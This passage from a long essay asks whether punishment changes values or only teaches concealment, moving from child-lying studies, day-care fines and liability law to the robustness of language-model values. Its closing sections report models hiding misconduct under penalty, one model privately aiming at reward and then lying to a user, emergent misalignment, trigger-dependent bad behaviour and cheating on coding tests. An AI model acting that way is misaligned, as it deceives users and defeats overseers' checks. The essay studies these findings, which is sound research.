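There is at least one exception. The economists Manudeep Bhuller, Gordon Dahl, Katrine Løken and Magne Mogstad used the random assignment of judges in Norway to measure the effect of prison, and found in 2020 that it cut the chance of a new criminal charge within five years by more than 25 percentage points. The reduction came from people who hadn't been working before their arrest. Many of them joined job-training programmes in prison and found work afterwards. It is hard to tell whether they now wanted different things or had found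 an easier way to get what they already wanted.

### Children who learn to lie

Researchers can observe concealment directly only if they know what people did when they thought nobody was looking. The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) describes such a study by the psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee, who tested 84 West African children, aged three and four, from two private schools in the same neighbourhood. Teachers at one school beat, slapped and pinched children in public, for offences as small as forgetting a pencil. Teachers at the other school used scolding and time-outs.

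An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, then left the child alone with it. Most children at both schools peeked. When the experimenter returned and asked whether they had, nearly all the peekers from the punitive school denied it, compared with just over half of those from the other school. The children from the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie when questioned further, which is difficult at that age because a child who claims not to have looked must also pretend not to know what the toy is.

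Parents had chosen the schools, so the two groups of children may have differed in other ways, such as how often their parents hit them. With only two schools, it is hard to separate the effect of discipline from the effects of other differences between them. But most of the harshly punished children still peeked, so the beatings had not taught them much restraint when they were alone.

*The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015) reports a later experiment in which Talwar's team varied the threat of punishment among 372 children aged four to eight. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work*, 251 of them peeked, and Time reports that about two-thirds of the peekers lied. Before asking whether they had peeked, the experimenter told some children that she would be happy if they told the truth, and others that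 they would be happy with themselves. Education Week (2014) reports that when children expected punishment, only the appeal to please the adult made them more honest. The appeal to the child's own standards worked better when children didn't expect punishment.

Harsher punishment can encourage lying. Suppose a child who confesses receives a punishment of size P, while a child who lies has a 25% chance of being caught and then receives 2P. Lying halves her expected punishment, from P to 0.25 × 2P. Suppose also that she dislikes lying as much as 3 units of punishment. She confesses if P is 4, because lying spares her only 2 units on average, but she lies if P is 20, because lying then spares her 10. Raising the chance of discovery to 60% would make confession the better choice at any severity, because the expected punishment for lying would be 1.2P.

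### When a fine becomes a price

Punishment can also change what people think a rule means. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay behind with their children. After four weeks of counting, six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who were ten minutes late or more. Twelve weeks later they withdrew it without giving a reason. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre each week:

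| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late parents couldn't avoid being noticed, since a teacher was waiting for them, and they knew they would have to pay. The certainty of being caught didn't deter them because the fine was so small. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that parents learned something from the fine. The parents' contract didn't mention lateness, so they might have worried that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, even after the centre stopped charging it.

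The attendance records also fit another explanation, that parents had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher and the fine turned her kindness into a service they could buy. If so, the fine weakened a good motive that had been the main reason parents came on time, and removing the fine didn't restore it.

Ten day-care centres in one city are too few to show that small fines generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual. When other researchers described a similar centre in an online survey, people said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, ask whether charging for plastic bags might increase their use, but in England the number of bags that large supermarkets handed out fell by more than 80% after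 a five-pence charge began in 2015.

### Do people obey rules they consider fair?

Tyler has long argued that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities are entitled to make and enforce it. In 1984 he interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Their view of legitimacy depended less on whether they had won or lost than on whether officials had listened to them, treated them politely and applied the rules evenly.

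The answers came from the residents themselves, and law-abiding people may think better of the police. Arrests also provide some evidence. The criminologist Raymond Paternoster and colleagues studied men arrested for domestic violence in Milwaukee. Those who felt that the officers had treated them fairly were less likely to be violent again than those who didn't, although both groups had received the same penalty.

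Randomised trials have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, police at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script that explained the reason for the test and invited questions. Drivers who heard it were somewhat more likely to say that the stop had changed their views on drink-driving, but only a minority returned the questionnaire. A similar trial in Scotland left drivers slightly less satisfied with the police. A polite script may not be enough to make people feel fairly treated.

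Restorative justice is a more direct attempt to change an offender's motives. He meets his victim, hears what the crime did to her and discusses how to make amends. In 2013, Heather Strang, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials with nearly 1,900 offenders. Offenders assigned to such meetings committed modestly fewer crimes over the next two years, according to police and court records. Before the random assignment, offenders and victims had generally agreed to meet, so the result may not apply to people who would refuse.

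These meetings don't teach anyone to avoid the police, and they are often less frightening than a trial. A change in how offenders felt about the harm is therefore a reasonable explanation for the difference, though the records can't confirm it. Tyler's findings are weaker evidence of a change in final values. A driver who respects the police may slow down on an empty road without caring more about pedestrians, and he might speed up again if he lost that respect.

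### Did Swedish law change Swedish opinion?

In 1979, Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children. The ban had no penalty of its own, although serious violence was already a crime. The government sent a brochure to households with children and put information on milk cartons, and by 1981 more than 90% of families knew about the law. Surveys found that 53% of Swedes supported corporal punishment in 1965, 26% in 1981 and 11% in 1994.

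The psychologist Joan Durrant credited the law with much of the decline in support. The criminologist Julian Roberts replied that opinion had been moving for years before the law passed, and the dates back him up. Support fell by about 1.7 percentage points a year from 1965 to 1981, and by about 1.2 a year from then until 1994. The surveys didn't all use the same question, so small differences in pace mean little, but there is no sign that the ban sped up the decline.

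Roberts's point doesn't settle whether law or opinion changed first, because the ban was the last of several reforms. In 1957 Parliament removed a special legal defence for parents who hit their children, and in 1966 it removed their remaining right to do so. Those changes may have helped create the public support that made a full ban possible. Parents also reported hitting their children much less over time. Some may have become unwilling to admit it, but later surveys of schoolchildren showed a decline too.

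American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, which makes it easier to see what followed each change. In a 2019 study, Eugene Ofosu and colleagues measured anti-gay bias using about a million people's test answers. Bias was already falling, and it fell roughly twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage. But in states that legalised it only when the Supreme Court required it in 2015, bias then increased. Legalisation granted a right and punished nobody, so these results are weak evidence about penalties. They suggest that a law can speed up a change people have begun to accept, but provoke resistance where they haven't.

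### Obedience that outlasts the threat

In 1965, the psychologist Jonathan Freedman published an experiment that distinguished obedience out of fear from a change in what children wanted. He told boys that it was wrong to play with an attractive toy robot, and warned some of them that he would be very angry if they did. Nearly all the boys in both groups obeyed when he left the room. Weeks later, another experimenter left them with the same toys without mentioning the ban. Most of the boys who had been warned about his anger now played with the robot, compared with about a third of the others.

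Freedman argued that a boy who resists playing with a robot after only a mild threat needs another reason for resisting, so he decides that he doesn't want to play with it. A severe threat already gives him a reason, which disappears when the threat does. The experiment was small and involved only a toy. A mild warning also has to be enough to make someone obey in the first place, and it would not have stopped a factory owner with $100,000 at stake.

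Repetition can also make obedience last. When Britain made drivers wear seat belts in 1983, the share wearing them rose from about 40% to more than 90%, and it has stayed high. Few drivers now think about the fine when they buckle up. But a habit depends on familiar surroundings, and someone who always wears a belt in his own car may forget to in the back of a taxi. A person who cares about surviving a crash has a reason to wear one in both.

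Punishment is most likely to produce lasting good conduct when concealment is likely to fail, when the person thinks the rule is fair and understands the reason for it, and when he has time to get used to following it. Even then, it mostly works through things he already cares about, such as fairness, his reputation or his victim's suffering. An offender who feels nothing for the woman he robbed may learn from a restorative meeting only how to sound sorry.

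Something similar can happen in machine training. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a visible sign of misconduct in a model could remove the sign and leave the misconduct. But the comparison with people is limited, because a fine gives the shop assistant a new reason to behave, and he responds to it according to the motives he already has. Training changes the parameters that produce the model's decisions, so it might remove a bad motive altogether, or it might make the model better at concealment even if the model never considered the risk of getting caught.

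## Can liability for actual harm tie sanctions to reality?

Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions test because regulators judged them by the exhaust they produced in a laboratory. If the law had made the company pay for every illness its cars' exhaust caused, cheating on the test would have saved it nothing. Reality's feedback is effective because it doesn't depend on opinion, and a penalty based on the harm itself is partly independent of opinion too.

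Strict liability is a penalty of this kind. Whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Under the more common rule, negligence, they pay only if a court finds that they took less care than they should have.

### Precautions that a court can't see

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared what people have reason to do under the two rules. Suppose a demolition firm is about to blast near some houses, and an accident would do $100,000 of damage. The figures below adapt an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002):

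| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Moderate | $3,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| High | $6,000 | 8% | $8,000 | $14,000 |

Moderate care has the lowest total cost to the firm and its neighbours. Under strict liability the firm pays that total, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, if the court demands moderate care, the firm can either spend $3,000 on care and owe nothing after an accident, or spend nothing and expect to pay $15,000. It again chooses moderate care. Both rules work here because the court can see what the firm did and knows what it should have done.

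Suppose the foreman could also walk round the site once more before the blast. This would cost $1,000 in time and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 7%, but no court could find out how attentively he had looked. Under negligence, the firm already owes nothing if it takes moderate care, so it gains nothing from the walk. Under strict liability, the walk saves the firm $3,000 in expected damages, so the foreman takes it. Shavell's own example of care that a court can't observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

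The same reasoning applies to how often people do something dangerous. If the blasting job would earn the firm $5,000 before the cost of precautions, the firm will accept the job under a negligence rule and keep $2,000 after paying for them. Under strict liability, its precautions and expected damages total $11,000, so it will turn the job down or look for a quieter method.

A negligence rule can even give a company a reason to stay ignorant. Shavell describes a drug company that might be able to develop a substitute without a harmful side effect. If it looks into this, its files may later prove to a court that it had the chance, so it may prefer not to look. Good's theorem assumed that looking doesn't change the facts on which success depends, and here it does. Under strict liability the company pays for the side effect whether or not it looked, so it has more reason to look. A negligence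 rule also favours care that is easy to prove. A doctor may order an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it leaves a record, whereas listening carefully to a patient's heart does not.

Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful. Courts can refuse to compensate careless victims, but they can't see all of a victim's precautions either. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the victim's losses and both sides' care can make both sides behave ideally, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that injurers could pay the state while victims bore their own losses. But someone would have to report the harm, and victims would have little reason to do so.

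Judges mostly use negligence rather than strict liability, which they generally reserve for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as using explosives. Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that requiring the activity to be uncommon is an error. American companies are strictly liable for defective products, but when the complaint is about a product's design, courts ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost. A single car may leave the factory with a cracked part, but every copy of a program has the same faults, so complaints about software will usually concern its design and fall under this exception.

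### Multiplying the damages

Even under strict liability, an injurer pays only if someone notices the harm and traces it to him. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should normally award more than the harm only when an injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The award should then offset that chance:

damages = harm ÷ probability that the injurer has to pay

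If a company does $10 million of harm and has to pay one time in four, the damages should be $40 million. It then expects to pay $10 million, as if it were always caught. If damages were only $10 million, it would expect to pay $2.5 million and would not spend $5 million to prevent the harm.

The formula also removes the reward for concealment, provided the court knows how well the company hid. If the company cuts its chance of paying to one in twenty, the award rises to $200 million, and the company still expects to pay $10 million. But if the court still assumes one in four, the company expects to pay only $2 million. The right multiplier therefore depends on how many similar harms nobody noticed, which is hard to estimate. For negligent injuries in New York hospitals, where about 1.5% of victims filed a claim, the multiplier would be at least 65.

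American judges could not award that much. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages, the part of an award beyond compensation, will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. The total award is therefore limited to roughly ten times the compensation, which is enough only if the defendant had at least about a one in ten chance of having to pay. Polinsky and Shavell add that American courts give weight to how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, rather than focusing on how likely he was to escape liability. When a company pays damages, the loss also tends to fall on its shareholders and customers, and often doesn't lead to greater punishment of the employees responsible.

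### Injurers who can't pay

Suppose the company that owes $40 million has only $15 million. It can't lose more than it has, so with a one-in-four chance of having to pay, its expected payment is $3.75 million. It will again refuse to spend $5 million to prevent $10 million of harm, and raising the damages won't change that. Its expected payment would match the harm only if the chance of having to pay were two in three.

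Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analysed this difficulty, named after the legal term for someone who can't pay what a court orders. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than its assets. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes injurers who can't pay from those who aren't caught. Earlier writers had often treated them as one group. The distinction is useful because multiplied damages can deter the second group but have no effect on a company that would already lose everything.

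Strict liability, unlike negligence, encourages hidden precautions, but it is worse at making poor firms take visible ones. If the demolition firm has only $40,000, under strict liability it expects to lose $6,000 with no care and $7,000 with moderate care, including the $3,000 cost of that care, so it will take none. Under negligence, it will still take moderate care, because spending the $3,000 frees it from liability altogether. The firm needs more than $60,000 to lose before strict liability makes it take moderate care, while under negligence $20,000 is enough.

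Governments can require insurance, as they do for drivers. If the insurer can observe how careful a company is and set the premium accordingly, the company pays for the risk it creates. If it can't, a fully insured company has nothing to lose from an accident and may take less care than an uninsured one. So the insurer has to do the inspecting that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

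Governments can also allow only companies with enough assets to operate. But Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this may exclude some companies that should be allowed. A small chemical plant might be able to pay for the $100,000 of harm it can expect to cause, but not for a rare accident that causes several million dollars of harm. A third option is to make companies take precautions before any harm occurs. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining such regulation with liability is generally better than using either alone, since regulators may know too little to set the right rules and injurers may escape being sued or be unable to pay.

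### Companies that arrange to be poor

A company can limit its liability by putting its dangerous work into a separate firm that owns very little. In 1990, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for signs of this by comparing American industries that exposed workers to carcinogens to different degrees. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This evidence is suggestive at best, because small firms could have multiplied in hazardous industries for other reasons, such as a general trend towards contracting out.

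Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, had a better test. In 1998, the Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's toxic waste. Some regional appeals courts had made parents pay more readily than that, so only the parents under those courts gained new protection. Akey and Appel found that toxic emissions from these parents' subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9% relative to emissions from other parents' subsidiaries.

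The subsidiaries polluted more because they invested less in controlling pollution, not simply because they produced more. Akey and Appel found that the increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof problem predicts. The increase was modest, perhaps because other pollution rules still applied and parent companies still had something to lose.

The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a later study with a much larger figure, in which each additional layer of companies within a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence that the layers cause pollution, since a group may put its dirtiest plants in its most distant subsidiaries without making any of them dirtier. Even then, people harmed by those plants could claim less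 compensation.

### Noticing, tracing and pricing the harm

Liability can lag decades behind harm, as it did with asbestos. Insulation workers breathed in the fibres for years before they felt ill, and mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. In 1935 the president of one asbestos company wrote to an executive at another, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". American courts began holding the manufacturers strictly liable only in 1973, in the case of Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation for 33 years and died before the court ruled in his favour.

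Johns-Manville sought bankruptcy protection in 1982. In the 1990s, the trust that took over its debts to victims cut payments to 10% of what each claim was worth. RAND Corporation researchers later estimated that victims received about 42 cents of every dollar that companies and insurers spent on asbestos claims. The rest went to lawyers and other costs. Most of the managers who had kept quiet in the 1930s had retired or died long before anyone could hold them liable.

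The 1935 letter also shows a limit to the argument that strict liability encourages a company to learn about its risks. The company gains by learning that its product is dangerous, because it can then make the product safer. But it also gains if nobody else finds out, because victims who can't connect their illness to the product won't sue.

Courts can make the opposite mistake and blame a harmless product. About 3% of babies are born with a major defect, so of the millions of women who took Bendectin for morning sickness during pregnancy, thousands would have had affected children even without the drug. Many sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The company won most of the cases but withdrew the drug in 1983, citing the cost of defending it. More than 30 published studies with over 130,000 patients had failed to show that it caused malformations, and in 2013 American regulators approved the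 same combination of ingredients again. The lawsuits penalised the company for what some parents and jurors believed the drug had done.

Someone also has to put a price on the harm. A builder can estimate the cost of repairing a wall, but there is no comparable estimate for a death, and jurors disagree widely about what one is worth. Other losses never reach a court. If a flattering chatbot persuades a man that he owes his friend no apology, he may lose the friend without suspecting the chatbot.

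### Should AI developers pay for the harm their systems do?

An AI system has no money of its own, so liability would have to fall on the people who build or use it. This could still help, because a developer can run experiments on a model and study its inner workings, which a judge can't do. A developer that expects to pay for any harm the model causes has a reason to look for bad values beforehand, even if the model passes the tests an inspector would run.

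The European Union has moved some way in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products that companies place on the market after that date. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

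The directive makes both easier to prove. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to show otherwise. People whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25 years to claim, up from ten under the old rules. Even 25 years would have been too short for many asbestos workers.

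The directive imposes strict liability only for harm caused by a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges have to decide what that level of safety is, so opinion still affects what counts as a defect. Companies can also generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

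American law is less settled. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several similar ones, so no court decided what part the chatbot had played in his death. Since that month, California law has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

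Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made a bolder proposal in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic risk from AI. Courts would treat the development of the most powerful systems as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and hold developers strictly liable. Developers would also have to carry insurance. Because some disasters would be too large for any insurer or company to pay for, developers would pay for the risk in advance, through punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

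Suppose that releasing a model early adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose also that the same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the developer expect to pay for the disaster, a court would have to add:

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

That is a thousand times the damage the smaller accident did, and far more than the Supreme Court normally allows. In 2007 the Court also ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, let alone for harms that haven't happened. Weil accepts that judges or legislators would have to change the law.

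The 1 in 100,000 estimate is a more basic difficulty. Anyone can inspect the $10 million of damage, but jurors would have to choose between experts whose estimates of the larger risk might differ by a factor of a thousand. The penalty was supposed to follow from harm, but it would depend mostly on whose forecast they believed. Weil's scheme also needs smaller accidents with the same cause to happen before the disaster. It would do nothing about a system that behaved perfectly until nobody could stop it, though it would work reasonably well for one that makes clumsy mistakes.

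Other critics object that developers receive only part of the benefit their products bring, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold models that would do more good than harm. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, supervised by government, should certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This would give them more certainty, but their liability would again depend on satisfying an inspector.

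### When nobody is left to sue

Some victims can't sue even when the cause of the harm is obvious. Animals and people not yet born need somebody to act for them. After a large enough disaster there might be no working courts, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue or to pay. A developer worth $500 billion that considered only its legal liability would treat a $500 billion accident and the end of humanity as equally bad. Raising the damages or proving the cause beyond doubt would not change this, because the developer can't pay more than it has.

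Weil's advance charge and compulsory insurance are meant to make developers pay before a catastrophe that would leave no one to collect. Regulators can also forbid a dangerous release. These measures all depend on people recognising the danger before the harm occurs, so they lose the advantage of using actual harm as evidence. The developers would die in the catastrophe too, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't depend on any court, but they will act on it only if they believe the danger is real.

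## Are the values of language models as robust as their knowledge?

If false beliefs are corrected more reliably than bad values in language models too, a model's knowledge should hold up better than its values. One way to test this is to put both under the same pressure and measure how much of each survives. The pressure could be further training, prompts written to make the model misbehave, or tasks unlike any in its training.

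A simple measure is the share of what the model learned that it keeps:

share kept = (score after − floor) ÷ (score before − floor)

The floor is the score of a model that never learned the material. On a quiz with four options per question, it is 25%, the result of guessing. A model whose score drops from 85% to 61% has therefore kept 36 of its 60 points above the floor, or 60% of what it knew. The floor for conduct is less obvious. Suppose the same pressure cuts the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses from 95% to 65%. The model has kept 63% of its good conduct, slightly more than of its knowledge, if it would have refused 15% of those requests without any safety training, but only 40% if it would have refused 45%.

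Researchers also have to test what the model does, because it can know what people value without acting on that knowledge. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, gave an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). In Anthropic's experiment on cheating at coding, the model sometimes reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless. To tell this lie, it needed an accurate belief about what people wanted to hear.

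### Why values might carry over further

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment generalises further than capabilities, relying on the difference between recognising a good outcome and bringing one about. Byrnes illustrates this in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* by saying that he has no idea how to make a new plague but is firmly against making one. So if people can give an AI system preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

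Millidge points out that the reward model in RLHF is often only a small addition to a much larger language model, and that developers put far less effort into it than into the larger model's abilities. Language models also seem to judge whether an act is ethical about as well as people do. People constantly discuss their values in the text that models are trained on, so a model learns about values with almost no extra training.

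But as Bensinger replied to Barnett, understanding human values isn't the same as caring about them. Millidge himself says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in a system that acts partly from learned habit.

He also argues that doubt about values is easier to handle than doubt about how to do something, which a system can resolve only by experimenting. If a system isn't sure whether an outcome would be good, it can assume it would be bad and leave things alone, which usually does little harm. But this caution helps only if the system already aims to avoid outcomes people would dislike, and it doesn't protect against mistakes the system is confident about.

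Millidge argues that judging is easier than producing, and his other arguments come from human life. He thinks that people's troubles mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and seldom from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. But people who are badly wrong about what is good are unlikely to count that among their troubles. Millidge also points out that small children know what they want long before they can get it. However, a toddler who wants his sister's toy has not adopted his parents' views on sharing, and developers are in the parents' position, since they need a model to adopt their values.

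### Would obedience survive new options?

Byrnes replies that a system may obey only in situations like those where training rewarded obedience. He imagines a designer who built the first humans 100,000 years ago, tested them in Africa and came back today. She had given them a taste for sweet food because it led them to eat well there. Now she finds ice cream and video games, and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Their inborn drives have not changed, but they have invented options she never planned for.

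A commenter answered that developers give models a far more detailed account of human values than evolution gave us, including court judgments, philosophy books and millions of personal stories. Developers can also fix faults they find in one generation of models before building the next. Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, without anyone retraining them. A system that learned by itself in this way could change a great deal between inspections.

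Byrnes leans towards pessimism but doesn't consider failure certain. He thinks the models available when he wrote in 2025 couldn't settle the question, because they couldn't yet build on their own discoveries for long without people. Experiments with fine-tuning and hostile prompts apply pressure from outside, so they provide only indirect evidence on his question, but they are still the best evidence of how firmly training fixes a model's values.

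### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, even when the new examples were harmless. This showed that refusals were fragile, but a model that stops refusing may simply have become more compliant.

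In 2025, Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without disclosing the flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about a fifth of the time to a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. In another version, the training examples contained the same code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class, so writing it didn't imply any wish to harm them. The model trained on those examples didn't give such answers to the unrelated questions.

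Evans told Qureshi that he has no complete explanation. His leading idea is that a chatbot plays a character, the helpful assistant, and that fine-tuning can change that character. A generally malicious character fits the training text better than a saboteur who is otherwise kind and honest.

In another experiment, his team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about one person's tastes and life, such as his favourite soup and composer. Together the facts matched Hitler. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and to express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the examples. It could do this only because it still had extensive knowledge of Hitler after the fine-tuning, and that knowledge determined how its conduct changed.

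Attempts to repair such models can give a false impression of success. Evans's team trained a model on many ordinary recipes and a few seafood recipes that contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A test that didn't mention the sea would have missed the problem. Fine-tuning misaligned models on good examples also made them look almost normal in standard tests, but the misconduct often returned when a prompt resembled the examples that had caused it.

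Evans doesn't think researchers understand well how the effect varies with a model's size and ability. Bigger models are clearly susceptible too, and they can do more damage when it happens.

### Teaching good conduct with stories

Developers could try to protect a model by giving it better expectations of how AI systems behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 invented documents, such as film plots and news articles, in which an AI system faced a choice and behaved well. The second was trained on the same number in which the AI behaved badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training.

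On multiple-choice questions about similar stories, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In conversation, the first two behaved about equally well on most tests, but the version trained on stories of bad AI systems did better on one test of concern for human well-being. When the models had to carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, their average scores for good conduct did not differ significantly.

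So the effect of the stories faded as the tests became less like them. This fits the view that values don't carry over well, but the effect of the bad example faded too. Stories about imaginary machines may also be a weak way to teach conduct, and OpenAI suggests there may have been too few of them.

The three versions also did equally well on tests of science and programming. That shows only that the stories didn't affect those abilities, which nobody had tried to change. OpenAI didn't report asking the models about the stories themselves, which would have been a more useful comparison. If the models could still describe the plots accurately after all the later training but no longer behaved differently because of them, that would have been direct evidence that knowledge lasts better than values.

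### Rewarding good conduct in one field

Another OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026), had much more encouraging results. The researchers rewarded models for good conduct instead of giving them stories about it. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations about health, in which they rewarded conduct such as honesty and openness about uncertainty. They compared this model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

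The model trained on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests in other fields, with an average gain of 11 percentage points across all 19. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 would mean it never cheated. That is a large improvement, but the model still cheated a lot.

The researchers tested several other explanations in a related experiment with conversations from many fields. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, conduct didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests they chose, so the rewards for good conduct seem to have mattered. The model that received those rewards refused 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%, but it also did better on the questions that neither model refused.

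A model might also behave better only because it recognises that it is being tested. To check this, the researchers used 16 tests based on real conversations with users. The model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points across all 53 tests. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then prompted the models to act as bad medical advisers. The ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model rewarded for good conduct fell from 0.455 to 0.336. If the floor is zero, the ordinary model kept 36% of its score and the rewarded model kept 74%. A prompt to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the rewarded model had not simply become harder to influence.

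Finally, they fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. These are the falls in score on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Model with no reinforcement learning | Model rewarded for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Medical conversations, professional version | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misconduct | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | 0.46 | 0.07 |
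| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first model again showed emergent misalignment, since bad medical training made it behave badly in general. The second model also gave much worse medical advice, but its behavior in other areas worsened far less. The rewards for good conduct may not explain this difference, because the first model had received no reinforcement learning at all. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

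The fine-tuning targeted medicine, and the medical tests score the advice a model gives. A model that has learned to give bad advice may still know what good advice would be. The second column therefore doesn't show that the model's values were more robust than its medical knowledge.

Evans also expects good conduct to spread from one field to others, but he told Qureshi that developers need far more than a general improvement. They want one particular kind of good conduct almost without exception, whereas there are many ways to behave badly. If a billion people use a chatbot in a month and each has a one in a thousand chance of encountering serious misconduct, about a million people will encounter it.

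### Does further training pull a model back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for the fragility of safety training. They start from the difference in size between pretraining, which is the text-prediction stage, and the much smaller stage that teaches a model how to behave. They compare the two to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls, the stiff spring stretches a little and the weak one stretches a lot:

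size of dataset × change in how well the model fits it = the same for both datasets

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as safety training, a little further training on something else would disturb the results of safety training about 1,000 times as much as the results of pretraining.

To test this, they fine-tuned small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers behaved better at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. The decline later slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models had mostly returned to their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. The researchers' theory assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, and they lacked the resources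 to test it throughout a model's training.

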